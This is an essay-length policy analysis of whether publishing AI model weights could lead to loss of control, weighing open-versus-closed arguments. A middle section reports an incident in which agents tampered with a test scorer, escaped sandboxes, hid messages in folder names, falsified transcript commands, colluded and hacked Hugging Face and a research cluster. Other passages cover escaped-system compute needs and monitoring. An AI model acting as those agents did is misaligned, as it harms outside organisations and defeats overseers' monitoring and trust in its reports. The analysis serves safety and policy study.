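Filtering and modular training are designed to remove the knowledge needed for particular kinds of misuse. They work best when that knowledge is precise and appears in relatively few documents. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on exact knowledge.

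Loss of control would depend on tendencies of this kind and on general abilities such as planning, programming and persuasion. A developer can remove a model's knowledge of virology and still have a useful coding assistant, but few customers would want a model that couldn't plan or write software. Training a model to accept correction might help, but anyone with the weights could try to undo that training.

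The worst-case study of gpt-oss didn't cover this danger either. OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up the improvement of AI, but Wallace and colleagues left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High level and unlikely to reach it with a little more training. That was reasonable for a model released in August 2025, but a much more capable model could be able to run AI experiments or copy its own weights to another computer, even without any knowledge of viruses.

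## How could published weights lead to an out-of-control superintelligence?

Safeguards that remove dangerous knowledge do little to answer the larger fear, that published weights could lead to a superintelligence nobody can stop. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor state the danger in a single clause and don't work out how it would happen. The full argument needs six premises:

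1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make it pursue the goals people intend.
3. A developer publishes its weights, or those of a model that is nearly as capable.
4. From then on, nobody can monitor every copy, correct it or recall it.
5. Among the many people who hold the weights, someone runs the model carelessly or sets it loose on purpose.
6. The model gains enough money, computers or influence to resist anyone who tries to stop it.

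An opponent of the argument needs to refute only one of these claims. But if people can build a superintelligence, can't align it and could lose a struggle with it, a closed superintelligence is dangerous too. Publishing the weights means many more people could make the mistake, and the developer loses the chance to undo it.

The published model might be the superintelligence itself. It might be weaker, but good enough at AI research to produce one. Or it might let outsiders continue developing more capable AI after the leading developers have agreed to pause.

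### Could people build it, and would it do what they intend?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design even better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for an American think tank, traces the modern worry about losing control of AI to him.

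Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep becoming more capable, but they think the usual idea of "superintelligence" is incoherent. They argue that intelligence has no single scale and that, because people can use AI, AI should be compared with people who use it. They expect AI to far outperform such people at only a few chess-like tasks. They predict, for instance, that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

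The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, notes that size has no single scale either. It is hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The group also sees no reason for the limit of ability to lie at the human level. Since 1980, when professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters of world events, researchers have found better ones, combined their judgements and given them better tools.

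The argument about open weights requires a system that is better than people at whatever would help it escape, such as hacking, planning and AI research. Testers can measure each of these skills separately. The argument doesn't depend on which definition of "superintelligence" is right.

Alignment is difficult because training rewards a model for what it does. A developer can check its behaviour, but two models with different goals may behave identically until circumstances change. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle one spot and hit the same targets for points. They think such an agent would be more useless than dangerous in the real world, since its owner would notice the problem and redesign it.

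That reply works less well if the system can recognise a test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect cases in which AI systems behaved differently under evaluation, concealed their reasoning, got round shutdown mechanisms or copied their weights to other servers. Some of these cases come from controlled experiments, which can reveal a tendency but don't show that the system could survive outside the laboratory. They concede that there is no hard evidence yet that AI could escape control. Their report came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but even that incident was not a full loss of control.

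Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, and better AI helps them detect deception as well as making it possible. Open weights should help because they let outside researchers inspect the model too. But researchers who discover a hidden goal after publication can only warn people about it, because copies of the model are already in circulation.

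### Who would publish a superintelligence?

A company that had built a superintelligence would have strong reasons to keep it private, including profit. The AI Futures Project expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open-source AI does, and is comfortable focusing on the companies. But for a developer that trails the leader, giving away a model may be the best way to win users. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model, so each developer decides for itself.

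This can go wrong even if all the developers mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members care only about the common good, and in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each member acts on a personal judgement of whether the step is wise, the group will take it more often than it should, because the member who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone.

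Suppose that ten developers each have a model that would be disastrous to publish, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising this. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and the others can't prevent the release by holding back. In reality their judgements wouldn't be independent, since they read the same research and watch one another. They also have commercial motives, which the philosophers left out and which could push all ten towards the same mistake.

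To counter the curse, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. A developer that followed it might withhold a model it believed to be safe if most of its peers disagreed. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that the three philosophers concede that history doesn't support the principle. Scientists who publish unpopular findings also act alone, as do employees who expose a company's wrongdoing.

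The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but it is weaker when a mistake is permanent. If even one developer wrongly publishes its weights, no developer can reverse it, whereas developers who wrongly hold back can still publish later.

### Would stronger closed systems keep it in check?

Even a published superintelligence might do little harm if much stronger systems already existed and obeyed people who wanted to stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project took roughly this position in 2025, in a comment on the forum essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models*. He and his colleagues had written *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might overtake people within a few years, and the essay criticized it for leaving out open models.

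Both sides assumed that open models were about a year behind. Kokotajlo thought that was too far behind to matter once AI began speeding up AI research. If research went ten times faster, for example, even the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured in 2026 would amount to 40 months of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo guessed that in 2028 a minor laboratory might publish a model as capable as one from early 2027. He expected that by then superintelligent systems in the economy and the armed forces could find and stop a terrorist group that used it.

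The essay's author replied that the story treats a runaway model as terrifying in 2027, and asked why it doesn't mention the public having an equally capable model a year later. Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident in his answer and that the story had very limited space. He added that in the story's darker ending, the leading powers would realistically strike first at any rival that seemed a real threat.

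Kokotajlo's answer depends on the strongest systems being trustworthy. The AI Futures Project itself argues that there is no defence if the defenders' AI is also misaligned. His answer would also require a great deal of surveillance, because somebody would have to find everyone running a dangerous open model before it did any harm. And it works only if progress speeds up sharply. If AI keeps improving at its present rate, open models will stay close behind closed ones, and nobody will have an overwhelmingly stronger system to police them. Slower progress would also give society more time to strengthen its ordinary defences before any superintelligence arrived.

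### A weaker model that does the research

Someone could use a published model to design a better one, use that to design the next, and continue without checking what goals the later systems had acquired. The first model would need to be good at AI research, and evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether current models are good enough.

*Import AI 467*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a test by researchers at Princeton University, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but weren't yet public. The people who wrote those papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission. The agents solved the engineering problems, but they settled on a narrow approach early, ignored feedback about the design of their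 experiments and struggled to abandon ideas that weren't working. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers, one of them strongly.

Other results in the newsletter are more impressive. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a piece of software in 14 hours, for $251, without seeing the original code. Epoch AI and METR estimated that the job would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Clark notes that people had chosen those problems, so the solutions don't show that AI can decide which questions are worth asking. Two rejected papers are also a very small sample. For now, AI seems able to speed up a human researcher considerably without replacing one.

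All these results came from closed models. Open-weight models may match them within months, but somebody who downloads one doesn't also get the computing power needed for AI research. Ideas for a better model often fail, and finding out which ones work means training models to test them. A large AI company can run many such experiments at once, while an outsider with a few rented servers would have to choose carefully which ones to run.

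But some improvements have been cheap. A commenter on *It Is Untenable* pointed out that about $4,500 of extra training had made a small open model competitive with leading ones at high-school mathematics, though it still did very badly at nearly everything else. Developers had recently found ways to train models to reason through a problem in steps, and others copied the methods within months. A single cheap technique probably wouldn't turn today's open models into a superintelligence. But if a future open model were already close to superintelligence, the last improvement might cost far less than the model itself did.

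### Carrying on through a pause

The leading developers might one day agree to pause. In 2026 about 1,300 employees of Western AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark reprints. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They warned that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

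Open weights would make a pause harder to maintain. Suppose the leading companies stopped development for a year while the best open-weight models were four months behind. If the open-weight developers kept up their pace, they would catch up after four months and have another eight to pull ahead. Anyone who had downloaded their models could also try to improve them. The leading companies would probably abandon the pause when they saw less careful developers overtaking them.

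However, the open-weight developers might not keep up their pace. Some of their progress seems to come from distilling closed models and copying ideas that the leaders have shown to work, and this help would run out if the leaders stopped. A pause that also covered the largest data centres would slow the followers further, because they need chips both to catch up with the leading models and to surpass them. Published weights are therefore a bigger threat to an agreement among a few companies than to one between governments that control most of the world's advanced chips.

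A pause could also increase other dangers. *It Is Untenable* accepts that slowing down might make the leading laboratories less likely to lose control of their AI. But some catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, wouldn't require a superintelligence. If a pause delays strong defensive AI, the public is exposed for longer to whatever people can already do with open models.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) covered how openness affects the race between developers, years before there were capable chatbots to publish. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. He thought openness about safety measures and developers' goals would plausibly be good in the long term too. But he warned that sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. The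 winner might then be unable to use any safety method that takes time or reduces performance.

A developer with a 12-month lead could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. If published models had cut the lead to four months, the same work would put it behind. The harm could happen even if nobody ran an open model recklessly, because it would come from a closed developer that feels it has no time to be careful.

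Bostrom also thought the verdict might depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to count all future generations equally. A seriously ill person might reasonably accept some extra risk for faster medical progress. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might live over the next million years would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent all of those future people from ever living.

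### One careless holder among many

Once a model is public, its safety depends on everyone who has it. Suppose that each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster with it, and that the holders act independently. Each then has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding one. The chance that all *n* of them avoid one is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 5 holders this comes to about 0.5 per cent, and with 1,000 holders to about 63 per cent, even though the risk for each holder looks negligible.

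The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. All the holders have the same model. If it has a dangerous hidden goal, they are all at risk, and if it doesn't, most of them may be safe. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has such a flaw. If it does, each holder has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and otherwise the chance is zero. Each holder's overall risk is still 0.1 per cent, but the risk for the group changes a great deal:

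| Number of holders | Chance of at least one disaster if holders are independent | Chance if the danger comes from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

If all copies share the same flaw, the risk can never exceed the 10 per cent chance that the flaw exists. Going from 5 holders to 1,000 still multiplies the risk by about 20, but further holders add almost nothing. Testing the model before release also becomes much more valuable, because finding the flaw protects every holder. Tests help less if the main danger is reckless holders, who could misuse a model with no hidden flaw.

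Some people will be deliberately reckless. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, but it achieved nothing. *It Is Untenable* predicts more such experiments, and expects people to run agents without safeguards in financial markets or cyberattacks to gain money or power. So even if the average risk is 0.1 per cent, most holders could pose almost no danger and a handful a great deal, and publishing the weights gives the model to all of them.

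The calculation also leaves out how much each holder uses the model. A company that runs a model for millions of customers has far more chances to cause a disaster than a student who runs it for an afternoon, so the formula could underestimate the risk from five large developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a failure by an inconspicuous user might be catastrophic, for example if an agent escaped and copied itself. They would rely mainly on the defences they recommend against criminals. If those defences work, each accident will be contained, even if many careless people hold the weights. The total danger then depends on how far one escaped system can get before somebody stops it.

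### How many chips would an escaped system need?

An escaped system would still have to run on physical machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes if compressed to four bits (half a byte) each. Nvidia's H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could just hold the weights, with almost no room for the text the model was working on. Servers usually hold eight of these processors, so one copy would probably need two servers.

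A company or university could easily afford this. Clark quotes a price comparison by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which implies that an H100, an older processor with less memory, rents for roughly $17,000 a year. At that price, 16 would cost about $270,000 a year. An escaped system might steal the money or the computing power itself. Clark also reports that in 2026 researchers built a prototype program that uses an open-weight model to spread between computers by itself.

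Running at a large scale is much harder. A million copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least ten million H200s. At up to 700 watts each, the processors alone would use 7 gigawatts, about as much as seven large nuclear reactors produce. Only big data centres could supply that much computing power, and their owners would notice who was using them. Hijacking home computers wouldn't help much, because a model this large would have to be split across dozens of machines that constantly exchanged data over slow connections.

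A dangerous system might not need a million copies. One copy can work on many tasks at once, and a thousand copies would fit on 10,000 to 16,000 chips, which a large cloud company might rent out without suspicion. Future models may also need fewer chips for the same ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that monitoring data centres for dangerous training runs becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Monitoring data centres for dangerous models being run would also become less practical if those models needed fewer and fewer chips.

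An escaped system might also earn the money to rent more chips. Patel estimates that if one H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it would be worth more than $250,000 a year in rent, about 15 times the current price. Until prices rose, such a system could earn far more than it paid for hardware and use the profit to rent more. But other businesses would be doing the same, and Patel expects the competition to push prices up. The escaped system would then have to outbid the world's largest companies for chips.

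Governments could make such growth harder by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent thousands of processors. That would help catch a system that was hiding, but it would do less to stop a company or state that chose to let the system run in its own data centre.

### Does capability bring power?

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and distinguish it from capability. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. A highly capable AI system with no money, no access to other computers and no one willing to act on its advice could change very little. Narayanan and Kapoor would use ordinary engineering to limit an AI system's power. An agent would get only the access its task requires, automatic cut-offs would stop it if it crossed a safety threshold,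 and people would be able to reverse its actions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the outside world limits how fast AI can improve itself. Software that learns chess can play against itself millions of times in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each improvement worked on slightly harder roads before they could safely try the next. Much of what organisations know isn't written down, and learning more about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people. They expect AI to do a gradually increasing share of AI research, with no sudden moment when it begins to improve itself.

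The AI Futures Project agrees that the change will happen without jumps, but thinks it could still be extremely fast. Its forecasters compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. They also question the example of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so the roads can't be what makes learning slow. Current AI needs too many examples, and a future system might need fewer. Such a system could learn a great deal about people from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations, without formal experiments.

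This reply is strong for driving but weaker for medicine, where even a system that learns perfectly from every patient still has to wait five years to see whether a drug causes harm that late. The forecasters accept that industry poses more barriers, especially where AI would need robots and rebuilt factories, but they don't think these are insurmountable.

The AI Futures Project also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious organisations. Hospitals may take years to approve a program that predicts infections, while their doctors are already asking ChatGPT about patients. In July 2025 an update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". X took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept using it. The project concludes that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces.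 AI companies can use their own models for research without anyone's permission. If they produced a superintelligence, it could help them get round later obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

Most of these replies apply better to a large AI company than to an outsider who has downloaded the weights. The company has data centres for experiments, daily conversations to learn from and connections to governments, and the outsider may have none of these. An open model could still become dangerous in an outsider's hands, but it would start with much less power because the outsider can give it only what they own.

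To get more resources, the system would have to earn them, steal them or persuade people to hand them over. The two camps disagree about how well ordinary defences would work against this. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is close to human level, but its forecasters compare using them against a much more capable system to relying on a good password when Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, is after you. They would rather make sure that the system is not motivated to attack. The developer of a closed model has a chance to do that, but anyone who holds an open model's weights can retrain it and undo the work.

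Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where an escaped system would need physical resources such as factories, laboratories or power stations, because their owners can refuse it access and cut it off. The argument is weaker where the system could get what it needed through a computer. GLM-5.3 can already turn some software flaws into working attacks, and many hospitals and utilities are slow to repair such flaws. A more capable successor wouldn't need those organisations' trust to break in.

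## Are a few closed developers safer than many open ones?

The largest known break-in by AI agents acting without human orders involved OpenAI models running on the company's own computers. OpenAI held the weights and employed people to watch for trouble, but it took more than a week to find out that its agents had attacked another company. Anyone who argues for leaving advanced AI to a few closed developers has to account for failures like this one.

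### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access, but the agents could still install software from an internal store. On 12 May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. The next day, others found such notes and began adding their own. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. One of the company's teams noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand what the notes meant.

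On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the store and it failed. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

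The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release.

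OpenAI let in three outside investigators from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would read their records and reject a code obtained by cheating. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked, and to tamper with it or with their own records. One agent coordinated much of this, handing out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

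About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet. Over the next three days the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. The attack didn't raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat.

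Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued after a different agent posted "GO".

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which had by then gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. The staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the link a day later.

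### What OpenAI could do because it held the weights

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it had options that no developer has after publishing a model. It stopped the tests, and by 23 July it had shut down every known use of the model family and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found one more version running and shut that down too. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

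If the research model's weights had been public in July, OpenAI could have stopped only its own copies. Anyone else could have run the same model, with the same persistence and willingness to follow other agents. An open-weight developer has all of OpenAI's options until it publishes the weights, so the difference between open and closed models matters most for dangers that testing misses.

But OpenAI didn't use these options in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT could make agents attack infrastructure over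 100 times less often. The company now expects staff to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

Monitoring also works only if the records are accurate. The agents falsified some of the commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. More capable agents might do this better. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

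Other closed developers have had this problem too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. These companies run powerful models with reduced safeguards, on a scale that hardly any user of an open model could afford. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test alone. A few closed developers may therefore account for a large share of the danger, even if they are more careful than the average person who downloads a model.

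### Progress that nobody outside can see

The public learned about OpenAI's research model because it attacked another company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first publicly described the message board on 5 August, 12 weeks after the first note. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the company could have kept the episode secret.

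The July 2026 industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The events at OpenAI support this warning.

A hidden improvement in capability would be more serious than a hidden accident. A company can use an unreleased model to do its own AI research, so outsiders who study the products on sale may be looking at older technology. The two camps disagree about how much this would speed up progress. But Kokotajlo and two other forecasters behind *AI 2027* agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, in their joint Asterisk essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that rapid, secret gains would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because nobody outside could oversee them or coordinate a response. They want companies to tell the public about trends in capability, the rules they try to instil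 in their models, how they control them, and their safety incidents.

Publishing weights would reveal only part of this, because a developer can release one model and keep a better one for itself. A law requiring companies to report internal incidents and large jumps in capability would address secrecy more directly, and it could cover models that nobody plans to release.

### A superintelligence without a rival

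If one company built a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else's AI and lost control of it, nobody would have an AI system strong enough to oppose it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, thinks this danger gets too little attention. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) criticises the darker ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills most people within hours. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

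Buterin gives rough numbers for an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects perhaps 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer, so an outbreak would die out or at least stop growing. The three factors are guesses, and they may overlap, since people already in quarantine gain little from clean air in the office. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

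He applies the same reasoning to hacking and persuasion. Software companies could use strong AI to find the flaws in essential programs before releasing them. People could run an AI that is loyal to them on their own devices, and it could warn them when another system is manipulating them. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls the general approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers, and keeping the protective ones out of any single authority's control.

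These defences would fail if the leading AI controlled the local authorities, could hack every defence at once, or could persuade people not to use them. Buterin thinks all three are most likely when one actor is far ahead. He thinks hostility to open models is risky because the spread of technology helps maintain a balance of power. But he doesn't think frontier AI work should speed up just because it is open source. He thinks superintelligence would be safer in 10 years than in 3, and safer still in 30. He describes his arguments as speculative.

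How far ahead is too far depends on how AI grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Buterin explained that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between a leader and a follower, while faster growth widens it. Suppose that capability doubles every 12 months and that the follower is 4 months behind. The leader is then always 2^(4/12), or about 1.26, times as capable. Now suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, with the follower taking the same path 4 months later:

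| Months since the leader began | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 21 | 8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The gap in months stays the same, but the follower becomes less and less able to restrain the leader. Open models that stay four months behind might keep a balance of power in the first case but not in the second.

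In the most detailed reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that an "open source bad" attitude is risky and that building a single dominant AI shouldn't be the plan. But he expected power to concentrate too quickly for Buterin's defences to work, and thought a six-month lead would probably be decisive. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was speeding up AI research. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned system, and he expected the extra alignment work to delay a company by more than three months.

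In the same discussion, Tom Davidson answered that an AI would need years to build the factories and other infrastructure for a takeover, so defenders who were six months behind could still matter. He took this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into one project. Lukas Finnveden warned that if several companies each built a misaligned superintelligence, the systems might cooperate against people and share the gains.

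The events at OpenAI give Finnveden some support. Agents with different tasks, running on two different models, cooperated on the same message board although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. But both models came from one company, and OpenAI thinks the behaviour resulted from training that taught agents to work together, so systems from separate developers might cooperate less readily. Another commenter doubted this because companies train their models with similar methods and data.

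Buterin's balance-of-power argument requires several independent developers of similar strength, and whether they publish their weights matters little. Three closely matched closed companies could restrain one another better than one closed company and many weaker open models could. His defence against persuasion depends more on openness, because a company can change whose interests an assistant serves if it runs on the company's servers, but an assistant on a person's own device changes only when the owner installs something new. A local assistant may not need to be as capable as the best closed models, so a society could get much of this benefit without publishing the most dangerous models.

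### Do central safety measures make AI more powerful?

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that central safety measures give AI too much data and authority. They have the same worry about what they call AI organisations, which are large groups of agents that work under the developer's control and alongside ordinary firms. They would prefer agents to join existing teams of people. They fear that measures meant to contain a superintelligence could help create one by giving AI more autonomy and a greater ability to organise.

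The agents on the message board behaved much like an AI organisation that nobody had planned. They divided the work, gave one another assignments and shared what they learned. This shows how quickly a large group of agents can become hard to supervise. OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate so that it would be more useful, so the episode doesn't show that safety measures were to blame. Somebody with an open model and enough computers could assemble a similar group.

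OpenAI's response fits their argument better. The company is using more AI to monitor its AI, and it eventually aims to build a system that can shut down a dangerous run without waiting for a person. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend automatic cut-offs, among other controls, and a monitor that can only stop runs has little power to abuse. The danger would grow if the monitor could also change permissions, move weights or decide which runs to restart.

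### Would a slowdown be easier with fewer developers?

AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. They asked for tools to slow automated AI development, but not for an immediate slowdown. Without such tools, a company that slowed down could not check that its rivals had done the same. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists among the signatories OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

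It is easier to check whether developers are following an agreement when there are fewer of them. Five companies form 10 pairs of rivals that have to trust each other, while 50 companies form 1,225. An outside inspector could replace that mutual trust with 5 or 50 visits, but would need to know whom to visit. Once a capable model's weights are public, nobody has a list of the people who are trying to improve it. Widely available open models therefore weaken an agreement even if every company that signed it complies.

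Buterin would base a slowdown on an international treaty covering the most advanced hardware. Such a treaty would suit open models better than a promise among companies would, because inspectors can count chips whether or not a model's weights are public. He worries that militaries would demand an exemption. If they got one, the only people still advancing AI would be those he considers the main source of risk.

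Relying on a small group of companies has its own risks. Competition may keep them from agreeing to slow down. If they did agree, the agreement could also protect them from newer rivals, and meetings about safety would give them a chance to discuss prices. A government could also take control of them. The American order that led Anthropic to turn off two Claude models in June shows how quickly a state can control a closed service.

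In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo described a worst case in which the heads of a company or two and an American president align powerful AI systems to themselves and answer to nobody. Solving the alignment problem would not help, because the systems would be doing what these people wanted. Kokotajlo's preferred safeguard is international coordination, which he compared to the UN Security Council. A commenter pointed out that five countries, including China and the United States, can veto anything the Council does.

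Buterin wrote more about this kind of danger in a later essay, described in ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. He names governments, corporations and civil society as centres of power that people both rely on and fear. An agreement between the leading companies and one government would join two of these centres. The agreement would be safer if more than one country enforced it and outsiders could see what the companies were doing.

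### Spreading oversight without spreading weights

Outside evaluators can reduce secrecy while the weights stay private. The investigation at OpenAI is the best example so far, and it shows how much such work depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI had planned for the three investigators to spend two days on the premises, but it invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data, and they spent six days there in total. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

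However, OpenAI chose the questions and the dates. The investigation did not cover the incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans for repair. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say the report discloses every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also write that, in some editorial decisions, they considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A legal right of access would relieve evaluators of that worry. Both camps in the *Asterisk* essay want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems regularly, during training as well as at the end.

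University researchers with secure access to the weights might find a dangerous tendency that the company's own staff had missed, and the company could still withdraw the model. But auditors and visiting researchers can't use the model for their own purposes. Such access wouldn't help a hospital under attack, and the company would still decide whom to serve and at what price.

Publicly owned models could help with that. Buterin supports an initiative called Public AI, partly to spread AI capabilities widely and partly to help the organisations that run essential infrastructure use new capabilities quickly. A public laboratory could keep its weights private and still offer its model to hospitals, water companies and small software projects. If it kept up with the leading companies, it would also be another of the independent developers that Buterin's balance of power requires.

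A national laboratory would have to spend as much as the leading AI companies to keep up, and a model a year behind theirs would be a weak rival. The laboratory would also give a government more power over AI, and one of the things people fear is a government seizing control of it. Several countries could share the cost and the control, as European governments do at the physics laboratory CERN. They would then have to agree on who may use the model and who can order a shutdown, and every extra site storing the weights would give thieves another target.

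## How can a policymaker choose without knowing which view is right?

A policymaker has to decide about open weights before the two camps agree, and either choice could do serious harm if she backs the wrong view. Researchers have proposed several ways to make the decision. She could estimate how much a release adds to existing dangers, how likely the worst outcome is, or how much harm society could absorb. She could also look for policies she could still defend if she turned out to be wrong.

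### Judging a release by what it adds

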